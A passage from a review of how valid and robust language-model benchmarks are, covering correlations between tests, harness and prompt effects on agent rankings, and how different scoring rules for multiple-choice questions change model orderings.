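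They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more on which formatting seemed to determine the ranking. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The ability benchmarks agreed with each other but didn't distinguish one ability from another. Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between benchmarks for the same ability was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks for different abilities. A table with one column for reasoning and another for knowledge may therefore report much the same thing twice. Safety benchmarks for the same concept agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower than for abilities.

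Desai and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks correlate because they share a concept or because they share a format. They used only the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, since each of these concepts has benchmarks in more than one format. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that a judge model grades. In a regression predicting the correlation between two benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept, so sharing a format raised the predicted correlation about twice as much as sharing a concept.

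They repeated the regression with only two formats, judged and not judged. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526, while the one for concept fell to −0.058, indistinguishable from zero. Older, weaker models don't explain this result, because the gap between the two coefficients was larger among the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards (0.84) than among the 27 earlier ones (0.43). When a second judge model re-marked four of the benchmarks, the gap across all the models stayed at 0.58.

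However, this second regression can hardly separate format from concept, because the two almost coincide. In the published list, no reasoning or comprehension benchmark uses a judge, and all but one of the refusal scores do, so any two benchmarks that share a judge are both about refusal. Campbell and Fiske's design requires every concept to be measured in every format, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not fully do this. The first regression is better evidence, since the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple choice and free answers, but it has the same weakness for refusal.

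The refusal score that doesn't use a judge comes from SG-Bench, which itself uses several methods under one name. In one part, the model receives disguised harmful requests and a judge decides whether it refused. In another, the model chooses between two options. This multiple-choice part ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like the judged refusal benchmarks did. It even correlated at 0.50 with analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test.

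Multiple-choice SG-Bench and the law school questions rank AI systems similarly, but they probably don't measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues analysed individual answers by fitting two statistical models to each pair of benchmarks. One gave each AI system a single ability that covered both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then checked which model better predicted held-back answers, using a measure on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved prediction by 0.030 for this pair, compared with an average of 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks on the same ability. Desai and colleagues don't treat either the rankings or this analysis as decisive.

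### Bias scores that follow the benchmark

The tests of bias come closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias. If the scores reflected the kind of bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the second average can't have been above 0.28.

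The method has a large effect here, but each benchmark has its own questions, format and scoring rule, so the result doesn't show which of these matters. The benchmarks may also define bias differently.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, may measure reasoning instead. Its questions are about short scenes. In one example, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. On average, the absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that developers reported when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

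OR-Bench's label did pass this kind of test. The benchmark measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, and its scores correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the abilities tested. Benchmarks that share a format can also rank models differently. Judge models grade both refusal and over-refusal, yet the average correlation between them was −0.42, because a model that refuses readily does well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal ones.

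### Worked examples in the prompt

Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with HELM's, which gives some evidence about using different methods on the same benchmark. HELM uses *few-shot* prompts, which include worked examples, while Desai and colleagues used *zero-shot* prompts, which include none. The two studies shared fourteen benchmarks. The average rank correlation between the studies was 0.25 on the four benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped because of formatting, and 0.74 on the other ten.

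Worked examples show a model what an answer should look like. Without them, many models began with an explanation and ran out of tokens, since several of these benchmarks allowed only 25 per answer. On Dyck, a test of matching brackets, Llama 2 70B produced nothing the program could mark. The zero-shot version of bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. These zero-shot scores depended heavily on whether answers fitted the required format.

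The correlations are weak evidence because the studies had only three models in common. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring models lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The contrast is also partly a result of selection, because Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks for disagreeing with HELM's rankings. The studies also used different temperatures, and HELM ran the basic versions of two Llama models while Desai and colleagues ran the chat versions.

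Agreement was also incomplete on the ten benchmarks they kept. Model rankings on the four free-answer benchmarks were essentially the same as HELM's, so the disagreement that lowered the average to 0.74 must come mostly from the six multiple-choice benchmarks, which Desai and colleagues consider largely insensitive to prompting.

A small experiment isolates the effect of worked examples better, although it used only one model, Phi-3.5 Mini. The model had to say whether online comments were toxic, answering true or false. With no examples and no instruction about the format, it almost never gave a usable answer. Adding two or four examples helped, but half of them had the answer "true", compared with 10.8% of the comments in the benchmark, and the model's answers moved towards an even split. A plain instruction to reply only with "true" or "false" solved both problems, and accuracy was then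 about the same with zero, two or four examples. At least in this case, a better prompt gave similar results with and without examples, so there was no need to treat the two methods as separate tests.

### The general ability behind most scores

Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, so it is hard to tell concepts apart by correlation. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling and running speed would correlate strongly because both improve with age. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities and still produce nearly the same ranking. General ability may also make the format effect look larger than it is, since reasoning and comprehension benchmarks both depend on it and none of them uses a judge. The analysis doesn't correct for this, but Desai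 and colleagues suggest removing the main shared component of the scores in future work.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, deals with the problem by including model size in the analysis. This approach builds on *latent factor models*, which explain many observed scores by a few underlying abilities. In earlier work of this kind on 591 models, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. Kearns suspected that such factors largely stand in for size, and so used a model with two layers:

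transformed score on a task = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to the task

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + whatever size doesn't explain

The transformation accounts for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 100%. Kearns fitted the statistical model to the results of 4,395 open AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor models did, after adjusting for complexity, and the dominant factor that had apparently reflected the AI models' size disappeared.

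This analysis can't reveal method effects, however, because all 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the scoring program always took the option the model gave the highest probability. If one task has confusing instructions, the effect becomes part of that task's error term. But if some models are better at this format, they gain on all 19 tasks, and the analysis counts that advantage as a capability. A stronger test would measure every concept in every format, as Campbell and Fiske proposed, and take account of model size. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme of traits and methods for language models, but it excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, which many ability benchmarks test.

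### When the concept has many sides

Two valid benchmarks can also disagree because they measure different parts of one broad concept. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs. These signs need not correlate with each other, and a lack of correlation doesn't make any of them invalid. Bias and privacy may be similar, since what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the setting.

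AI benchmarks often measure broad or disputed concepts. In their review of 445 papers, Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities. Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers might contest. When scores on two such benchmarks correlate weakly, the disagreement could come from their methods or their definitions. Evaluators can rule out a difference in definition by asking the same questions in several formats, so that only the method differs.

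Only 35.2% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar concepts, the minimum needed to check convergent validity. They also found that 21.1% required a structured output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell a formatting mistake from a wrong answer.

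Benchmark developers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing the test differently. GSM8K's school mathematics problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning, and its creators gave their own model a calculator. An evaluator who doesn't provide one is testing arithmetic too. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model give its answer as an expression, such as 17 × 24, which the scoring program works out. The score would then depend much less on whether the model had a calculator.

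### Does it matter if the score predicts well?

People who want to keep one benchmark and one ranking can reply that a company choosing a model wants to know how well it will do the company's work. If a score predicts that, the company can use it without knowing whether it measures reasoning, knowledge or skill at multiple choice. Psychologists call a score's ability to predict such outcomes *predictive validity*, and on Messick's account it is good evidence for using the score in that way.

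Benchmark scores can predict performance even without a clear construct. Kearns describes how Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models to three numbers. They chose the combinations of scores that captured the most variance, without deciding in advance what ability each one represented. The three numbers captured 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone about 80%. These numbers predicted performance on other, more complex tasks better than the models' size or training compute did, even though Kearns thinks the first number mostly reflects size.

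However, Ruan and colleagues predicted results on other benchmarks, and there is less evidence about real use. Only 31.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Working out what the scores measure may also improve the predictions. Kearns's model, which separates capabilities from task-specific error, predicted results on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

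The invented matrix shows both the appeal and the risk of relying on prediction. Suppose a company needs a model that reasons well in written answers, and the judged reasoning score reflects how well models do this. The judged refusal score correlates with that score at 0.55, while the multiple-choice reasoning score correlates with it at only 0.30. The refusal score would therefore be the better predictor, and the company could do fairly well by using it to choose models. But if a developer then trained its model to refuse more harmful requests, the model's refusal score would rise and the company might buy it, although it reasoned no better than before.

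## Does the order of models survive a change of harness or prompt?

Changing the harness or the prompt changes scores, but that doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants a ranking if the models stay in the same order. Hardy and colleagues used 22 agent benchmarks to test whether the order holds. Nine come from HAL, Princeton's leaderboard, and cover 54 models and 13 harnesses, with each reasoning-effort level of a model counted as a separate model. The other 13 come from Harbor-Index, a set of difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from many benchmarks.

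On the nine HAL benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient for fixed pairs of model and harness ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, so the pairs would finish in almost the same order if someone repeated the tests on similar tasks. For models alone, the coefficient ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The table shows the coefficient for models on each benchmark and the value it would reach if evaluators could add similar tasks without limit.

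| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Pairs tested | Coefficient for models | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
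| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The largest gain from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline. The gain would be 0.005 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites. That benchmark already has 300 tasks, and its ranking is unreliable because the two harnesses favour different models.

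### How often two harnesses agree

To measure this directly, Hardy and colleagues define *inter-scaffold reliability*. It is the correlation to expect between models' scores in two harnesses drawn at random, when both harnesses use the same tasks:

reliability = [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/tasks] / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/tasks + σ²(model×harness) + σ²(residual)/tasks]

The idea comes from studies of whether two human markers rank the same essays in the same order. The model×task term is in the numerator because a model that happens to be good at these particular tasks benefits in both harnesses. The last two terms of the denominator vary between harnesses, which makes the two rankings differ.

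The estimates run from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, we can convert each into the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places when the harness changes:

chance of a swap = 1/2 − arcsin(reliability)/π

The correlation of 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard implies about a 17% chance that a pair of models swaps order, and the 0.151 for Online Mind2Web implies a 45% chance. These estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard (swaps in 28% to 10% of pairs) and 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web (50% to 30%). The intervals don't overlap, so the benchmarks probably do differ in how often models swap order.

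Kapoor and colleagues, who built HAL, report that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. This pattern would produce the low figure. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have favoured one developer's models.

CORE-Bench Hard has the highest reliability, although its harnesses produce very different scores. Its specialised harness beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled when it was switched to Claude Code. But the models on this benchmark range from very weak to very strong, so a harness has to help one model much more than the rest to move it past many of them.

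### What the nine benchmarks can't settle

Most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. For those, subtracting the number of models from the number of pairs gives the number of models that ran in both. Only one model ran in both on USACO, a set of programming contest problems, and only two on SWE-bench Verified Mini, so the coefficients for these two benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. GAIA, AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web are better evidence because 10 to 13 models ran in both harnesses.

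The harnesses aren't a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a specialised harness with a general-purpose one, and these probably disagree more than two harnesses of the same kind would. The three harnesses that Hardy and colleagues list for TAU-bench Airline include the few-shot harness, which Kapoor and colleagues discarded because its worked examples included real test tasks. The largest gain from unlimited tasks, 0.097, comes from this benchmark.

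Pooling all nine benchmarks gives a steadier estimate, because many models and one general-purpose harness appear on several of them. On the log-odds scale, differences between models that persist across benchmarks have a variance of about 0.61. The fit between a model and a harness adds only about 0.13 when it holds across benchmarks, and about 0.30 when it is specific to one benchmark. These variances are calculated here from the published standard deviations. They suggest that a harness that suits a model for web browsing may not suit it for programming. Li and colleagues found the same with Claude Opus 5, which did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but better in OpenHands on another.

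This helps explain why testing on several benchmarks makes a ranking more dependable. Advantages that exist on only one benchmark partly cancel in the average. Hardy and colleagues project a coefficient of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine with the same total number of tasks. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

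They also checked whether a ranking adjusted for the effects of harnesses and tasks holds elsewhere. They compared this ranking with results on four agent benchmarks outside the analysis, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The adjusted ranking averaged 0.789, against 0.463 for a ranking by simple average of HAL scores. It did better on all four benchmarks, but three of them had only six or seven models in common with HAL, and the difference on any single benchmark could be due to chance.

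### Fifty repairs in two harnesses

HAL's leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* shows how much a single model's score can differ between two harnesses. The benchmark has 50 software repairs. One harness is SWE-Agent, which researchers designed for editing code, and the other is HAL's general-purpose agent. The page lists more models tested in both harnesses than Hardy and colleagues had. The table gives the better and worse result for some of these models.

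| Model | Better harness | Worse harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 10% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | 54% | 46% | 8 |

Kapoor and colleagues tested 12 models in two harnesses, and 11 of them scored higher in SWE-Agent. OpenAI's models lost between 34 and 48 points in the worse harness, while Anthropic's lost between 8 and 34. o4-mini at low effort and Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort tied at 54% in the better harness but were 40 points apart in the worse one.

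A model that repairs half the programs in one harness and almost none in another can evidently program, but it probably couldn't work with the second harness's tools or output format. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is, and they modified several to prevent this.

Most of the order stays the same despite these large gaps. Fifteen models on the page have a score in each harness, which makes 105 pairs. If SWE-Agent always gave the higher score, 75 pairs have the same order in both harnesses, 17 reverse, and 13 are tied in at least one. The true counts will differ somewhat, because SWE-Agent gave the lower score in one of the 12 comparisons. Ten of the reversals are between two models from the same developer, and the other seven are between an OpenAI model and another developer's model. In one of those seven, o3 beat DeepSeek V3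 by 22 points in the better harness and trailed it by 10 in the worse.

Each task is worth 2 points, though, and most models had only one run. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 54% and 68% in its two runs with its better harness. A few of the 17 reversals could therefore be chance, but the 40-point gap that opened between o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 is too large to be chance.

### When several harnesses count as the standard one

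SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software repair tasks from Scale AI, which ran every model in the SWE-Agent harness. In the first results from Scale Labs, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%. A later table on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page used the same harness, but with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. There, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 36.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first at 43.7%. GPT-5's score rose by 13 points without a change of harness, nearly twice the 7.4-point gap between the two models in the later table. Some of the rise may come from the reasoning effort, since the first results don't specify a level.

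Other evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro also use one harness for all models, but not the same one. The Center for AI Safety uses Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). By September 2026, Scale's own table mixed harnesses. A footnote marks its top three entries as runs in mini-SWE-agent, according to *swe bench pro*, a blog post by the software vendor Morph.

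Few results compare such harnesses on the same models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on a website that collects published results, lists these from February 2026. They are second-hand, so they need more caution than HAL's results.

| Model | SWE-Agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
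| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | not listed |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 comes first in all three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes second in two of them but last of the six models in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next rises from last in SWE-Agent to second in mini-SWE-agent. But the five models below Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent are within 2.7 points of each other. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single runs on this benchmark varied by at least 2.2 points even when the setup stayed the same, so the order of those five may mean very little.

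Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop looks more reliable because it recurs on other tasks. Switching from SWE-Agent to mini-SWE-agent lowered its score by 7.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 and 1.4 points, respectively, so its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro grew from about 1 point to about 7, but their order stayed the same.

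The same problem arises when evaluators change their own harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a major upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, after which models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI re-ran important models and now leaves the earlier scores out of its main chart.

### Similar scores at very different cost

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Naman Vats and Oleg Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). Each model's pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero.

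Each harness also had its own pattern of failure. In Goose, most failures came from faulty reasoning. In OpenHands-SDK, agents failed at checking their work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they sat idle until time ran out. Both models showed the same three patterns, so Vats and Golev attribute the failures to the harnesses. If a harness causes the same kind of failure in every model, its effect largely cancels out when an evaluator compares models. This may be why the effect on pass rates was so small.

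The experiment is too small to rule out reordering. Eight points is four tasks out of 50, and a test of this size could easily miss a real difference of several points. The experiment also compared only two models, so only one pair could change order. In a larger study by Shi and colleagues, the gap between models was 5.2 times the gap between harnesses. This also suggests that the order is stable, but the study wasn't designed to detect swaps between similar models.

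Token use varied far more than the pass rate, with the tokens used per solved task differing by up to a factor of 40 between harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues found something similar on Online Mind2Web, where Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their scores were only two percentage points apart. A ranking that holds without a spending limit might not hold under a tight budget, because an expensive combination of model and harness would run out of money before it finished.

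### A hundred ways to ask a question

Question-answering benchmarks usually have little or no harness, and evaluators mainly vary the prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed more than eight million answers from 15 models to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The answers came from an earlier project and covered 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 versions of the prompt.

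They calculated a range of plausible ranks for each model by testing it against every other model. If two of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank must lie between third and sixth. The width of the range depends on whether the evaluator treats the subjects or the prompts as the sample, because the tests check whether the result would hold if that sample were drawn again.

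Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that model rankings vary more by subject than by prompt. On clinical knowledge, for instance, the models fell into distinct groups, while on virology they were almost level. When they treated the subjects as a sample, the models' ranges of plausible ranks overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. When they treated the prompts as a sample, nearly all the models were clearly separated. A random 57 of the prompts gave consistent results, so the larger number of prompts doesn't by itself explain the difference.

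This is good evidence that subject matters more than wording, but it doesn't show that one prompt is enough. The clear separation is for scores averaged over 100 prompts, which cuts the standard error due to prompt wording to a tenth of its single-prompt value. Differences between subjects don't make a comparison on the full MMLU unfair, because everyone who runs it uses the same 57 subjects, whereas the prompt differs from one evaluator to the next. Subject differences do limit what the ranking shows about a subject that isn't in the exam.

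Prompts can matter more when models write longer answers. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 European Union legal documents for *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They chose summarisation because it gives models the most freedom in how to respond. They used three prompts: a generic instruction, their standard prompt with a role and some context, and a detailed one that asked for four set sections.

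On the overall quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, the typical model's highest and lowest results across the three prompts differed by 0.034. The best and worst models were 0.242 apart, so the prompt effect was about 14% of the spread between models. Part of that effect was a shift shared across models, since the average score rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.694 with the detailed one.

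Some models moved by as many as seven places, even though the prompt effect was only 14% of the distance from first place to last. A model only has to pass its neighbours to change rank. If the 15 models were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 0.017 apart, and a shift of 0.034 would move a model two places. The middle of the table was crowded, so small shifts moved models further. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts, and Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

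The average Kendall's τ between the rankings from different prompts was 0.683, which means that about 16% of model pairs swapped order. Changing the harness on CORE-Bench Hard, the steadiest agent benchmark, had a similar 17% chance of swapping a pair. The two sets of models differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that rewording a prompt can disturb a ranking about as much as changing the harness does there.

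### Why the results differ

Task length probably explains part of the contrast between agents and exams. Suppose models A and B both complete 99% of steps correctly in one harness, but in a second harness A stays at 99% and B drops to 98%. A then leads by one point on one-step tasks, but on tasks where 50 steps must all succeed, A solves 61% and B solves 36%.

Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the gap would usually grow more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues looked through the logs of three benchmarks and found that on two of them almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. On all three, agents that corrected an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. A harness that reports errors clearly gives a model more chances to correct them, and models may differ in how well they use those chances.

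Length doesn't explain everything, since Vats and Golev also used command-line tasks and found small effects. How close the models are in performance matters at least as much. Hardy and colleagues' pooled variances allow a rough estimate of this effect. Within one benchmark, the variance between models is about 0.88 and the variance from how well models suit harnesses is about 0.43. With unlimited tasks, inter-scaffold reliability would be 0.67, and 27% of model pairs would swap order when the harness changed. If evaluators compared only models that were half as far apart, the variance between them would fall to 0.22. With the same harnesses, reliability would drop to 0.34 and 39% of pairs would swap.

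People comparing the leading models are usually in the second situation, as Zhang and colleagues were with their three closely matched models.

Memory management may be the most important design difference between harnesses, at least on long tasks. Two of the three harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment summarised old steps, but the harnesses also differed in other features. OpenAI roughly tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two memory settings, but it tested them only on its own model. Neither result shows that memory alone changes the order of models from different developers.

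### An experiment that would settle it

Evaluators could test whether the order holds by running every model in every harness several times. They might take ten models, five of similar ability and five of widely varying ability, and eight harnesses from independent teams. They would have to choose the harnesses before seeing any results and check that each can run every model without technical faults. With 100 tasks, half of them short and half long, and three runs of each combination, the experiment would need 24,000 runs.

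That is fewer than the 29,923 HAL runs that Hardy and colleagues analysed, and those runs left most combinations of model and harness untested. HAL's first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, so at the same average price this experiment would cost about $44,000, though newer models may cost more. Turning memory management on and off in a few of the harnesses would test that explanation separately, and trying several prompt wordings on a set of exam questions would extend the test to question answering.

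The repeated runs are essential because models also swap places by chance. HAL rarely ran the same model on the same task in the same harness twice, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate chance from a model's advantage on one task in one harness. In the full experiment, evaluators could count how many pairs of models swap places between two runs in the same harness, and how many swap between two harnesses. If the counts were about equal among the five close rivals, one harness would be enough to rank them. If many more pairs swapped between harnesses, their ranking would depend on which harness the evaluator chose.

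## Do different ways of scoring an answer agree?

Even when every model gets the same question in the same words, the evaluator has to choose among several rules for deciding what counts as the model's answer and whether it is right. A rule that suits some models better than others can change their ranking, just as a harness can.

### One question under six rules

Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can score answers without having the model write anything. The table applies six scoring rules to an invented question, "What is the main cause of the tides?", with the options A, "Wind", and B, "The Moon's gravity".

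| Rule | What the evaluator sees | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | A 0.3, B 0.6 | Right |
| Log-probability of the option text | "Wind" −2, "The Moon's gravity" −4 | Wrong |
| The same, divided by length | "Wind" −2, "The Moon's gravity" −1 | Right |
| Written answer, exact match with the key | "Mostly the pull of the Moon" | Wrong |
| Written answer, matched to the key by a second model | "Mostly the pull of the Moon" | Right |
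| Written answer, graded by a judge model without the key | "Mostly the pull of the Moon" | 4 out of 5 |

To get the probability of a whole phrase, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. "Wind" is one token with a log-probability of −2, or about 14%. The four tokens of "The Moon's gravity" add up to −4, or about 2%, so "Wind" scores higher. Every extra token lowers the total, so this rule favours short options. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2 for "Wind" and −1 for "The Moon's gravity", so the correct answer scores higher. But division can overcorrect, because a long phrase gets a good average if its last words are easy to guess from its first.

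For the last three rules, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model judging that answer has to know what causes tides, unless it has the answer key and only has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing.

### Three scores for one exam

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three programs for running MMLU. The original program, from the University of California, Berkeley, takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer. HELM's program gives credit only if the right letter is the most probable of all possible next tokens, so a model that would have written "Zygote" gets no credit. EleutherAI's program compared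 the probabilities of the complete options, including both letter and text.

Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard, put eight models through all three. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
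| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original and HELM scores differ by at most 2.4 points for any of the eight models. In EleutherAI's version, Falcon-40B rises from third place to first, and five of the 28 pairs of models change order compared with the original.

Falcon may have been better with full answers and LLaMA with letters, but a software fault also lowered LLaMA's scores. According to a reply on Hugging Face's forum, LLaMA models handle spaces differently, and an earlier version of EleutherAI's program had put them at a disadvantage. In another discussion there, a Hugging Face user reported that LLaMA's MMLU scores looked normal after two corrections to the code. The three prompts also differed slightly. The episode shows that an MMLU score meant little without the name of the program that produced it, but not how much of the difference came from the scoring rule.

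Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, better isolated the effect of the scoring rule. They gave 11 open models identical MMLU prompts and scored them by two rules: the probability of each option's letter, and the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 17 points lower under the second rule, and 8 of the 55 pairs of models changed order (counted from the published scores). Under a third rule, the *cloze* method, each prompt included only one option, so the model could not compare the options directly, and 13 pairs changed order. Small changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the exam's subject, barely affected the order.

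Many of the 13 reversals were between models with similar scores, because the cloze method shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 32 points to 9. The results for Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, are stronger evidence that the methods disagree. It came third by letters, with 61.1%, and eighth by cloze, with 42.4%, while Llama-2-7B lost only one point. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions normally scored by cloze, switching to letters raised Yi-6B's score by 28 points and moved it from seventh place to fourth. It seems to have been unusually good at picking letters. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that its developers had fitted it too closely to the style of the benchmark, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public. Across all their experiments, which also included reordering the options and replacing the letters with rare symbols, models moved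 by up to eight places.

The scoring rule that gives the highest accuracy can also differ from model to model. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, tested four models on irony, metaphor, humour and other nonliteral language. Letter probabilities gave the highest accuracy for three of the models. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did best when it wrote its own answers and the researchers marked them by hand. For another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, the best rule changed with the kind of language. Each kind had only 20 to 40 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, a researcher could make a model look better by trying every rule and publishing only the highest score.

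### From probabilities to written answers

Evaluators have largely stopped using option probabilities to score leading chat models, partly because they can't get them. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that HELM's MMLU leaderboard asks models to write the letter because many developers' interfaces, including the one for Anthropic's Claude 3, don't provide probabilities. Claude 3 answered in full sentences, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Option probabilities are even less suitable for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because the probability of a letter straight after the question is a poor guide to the answer they would reach.

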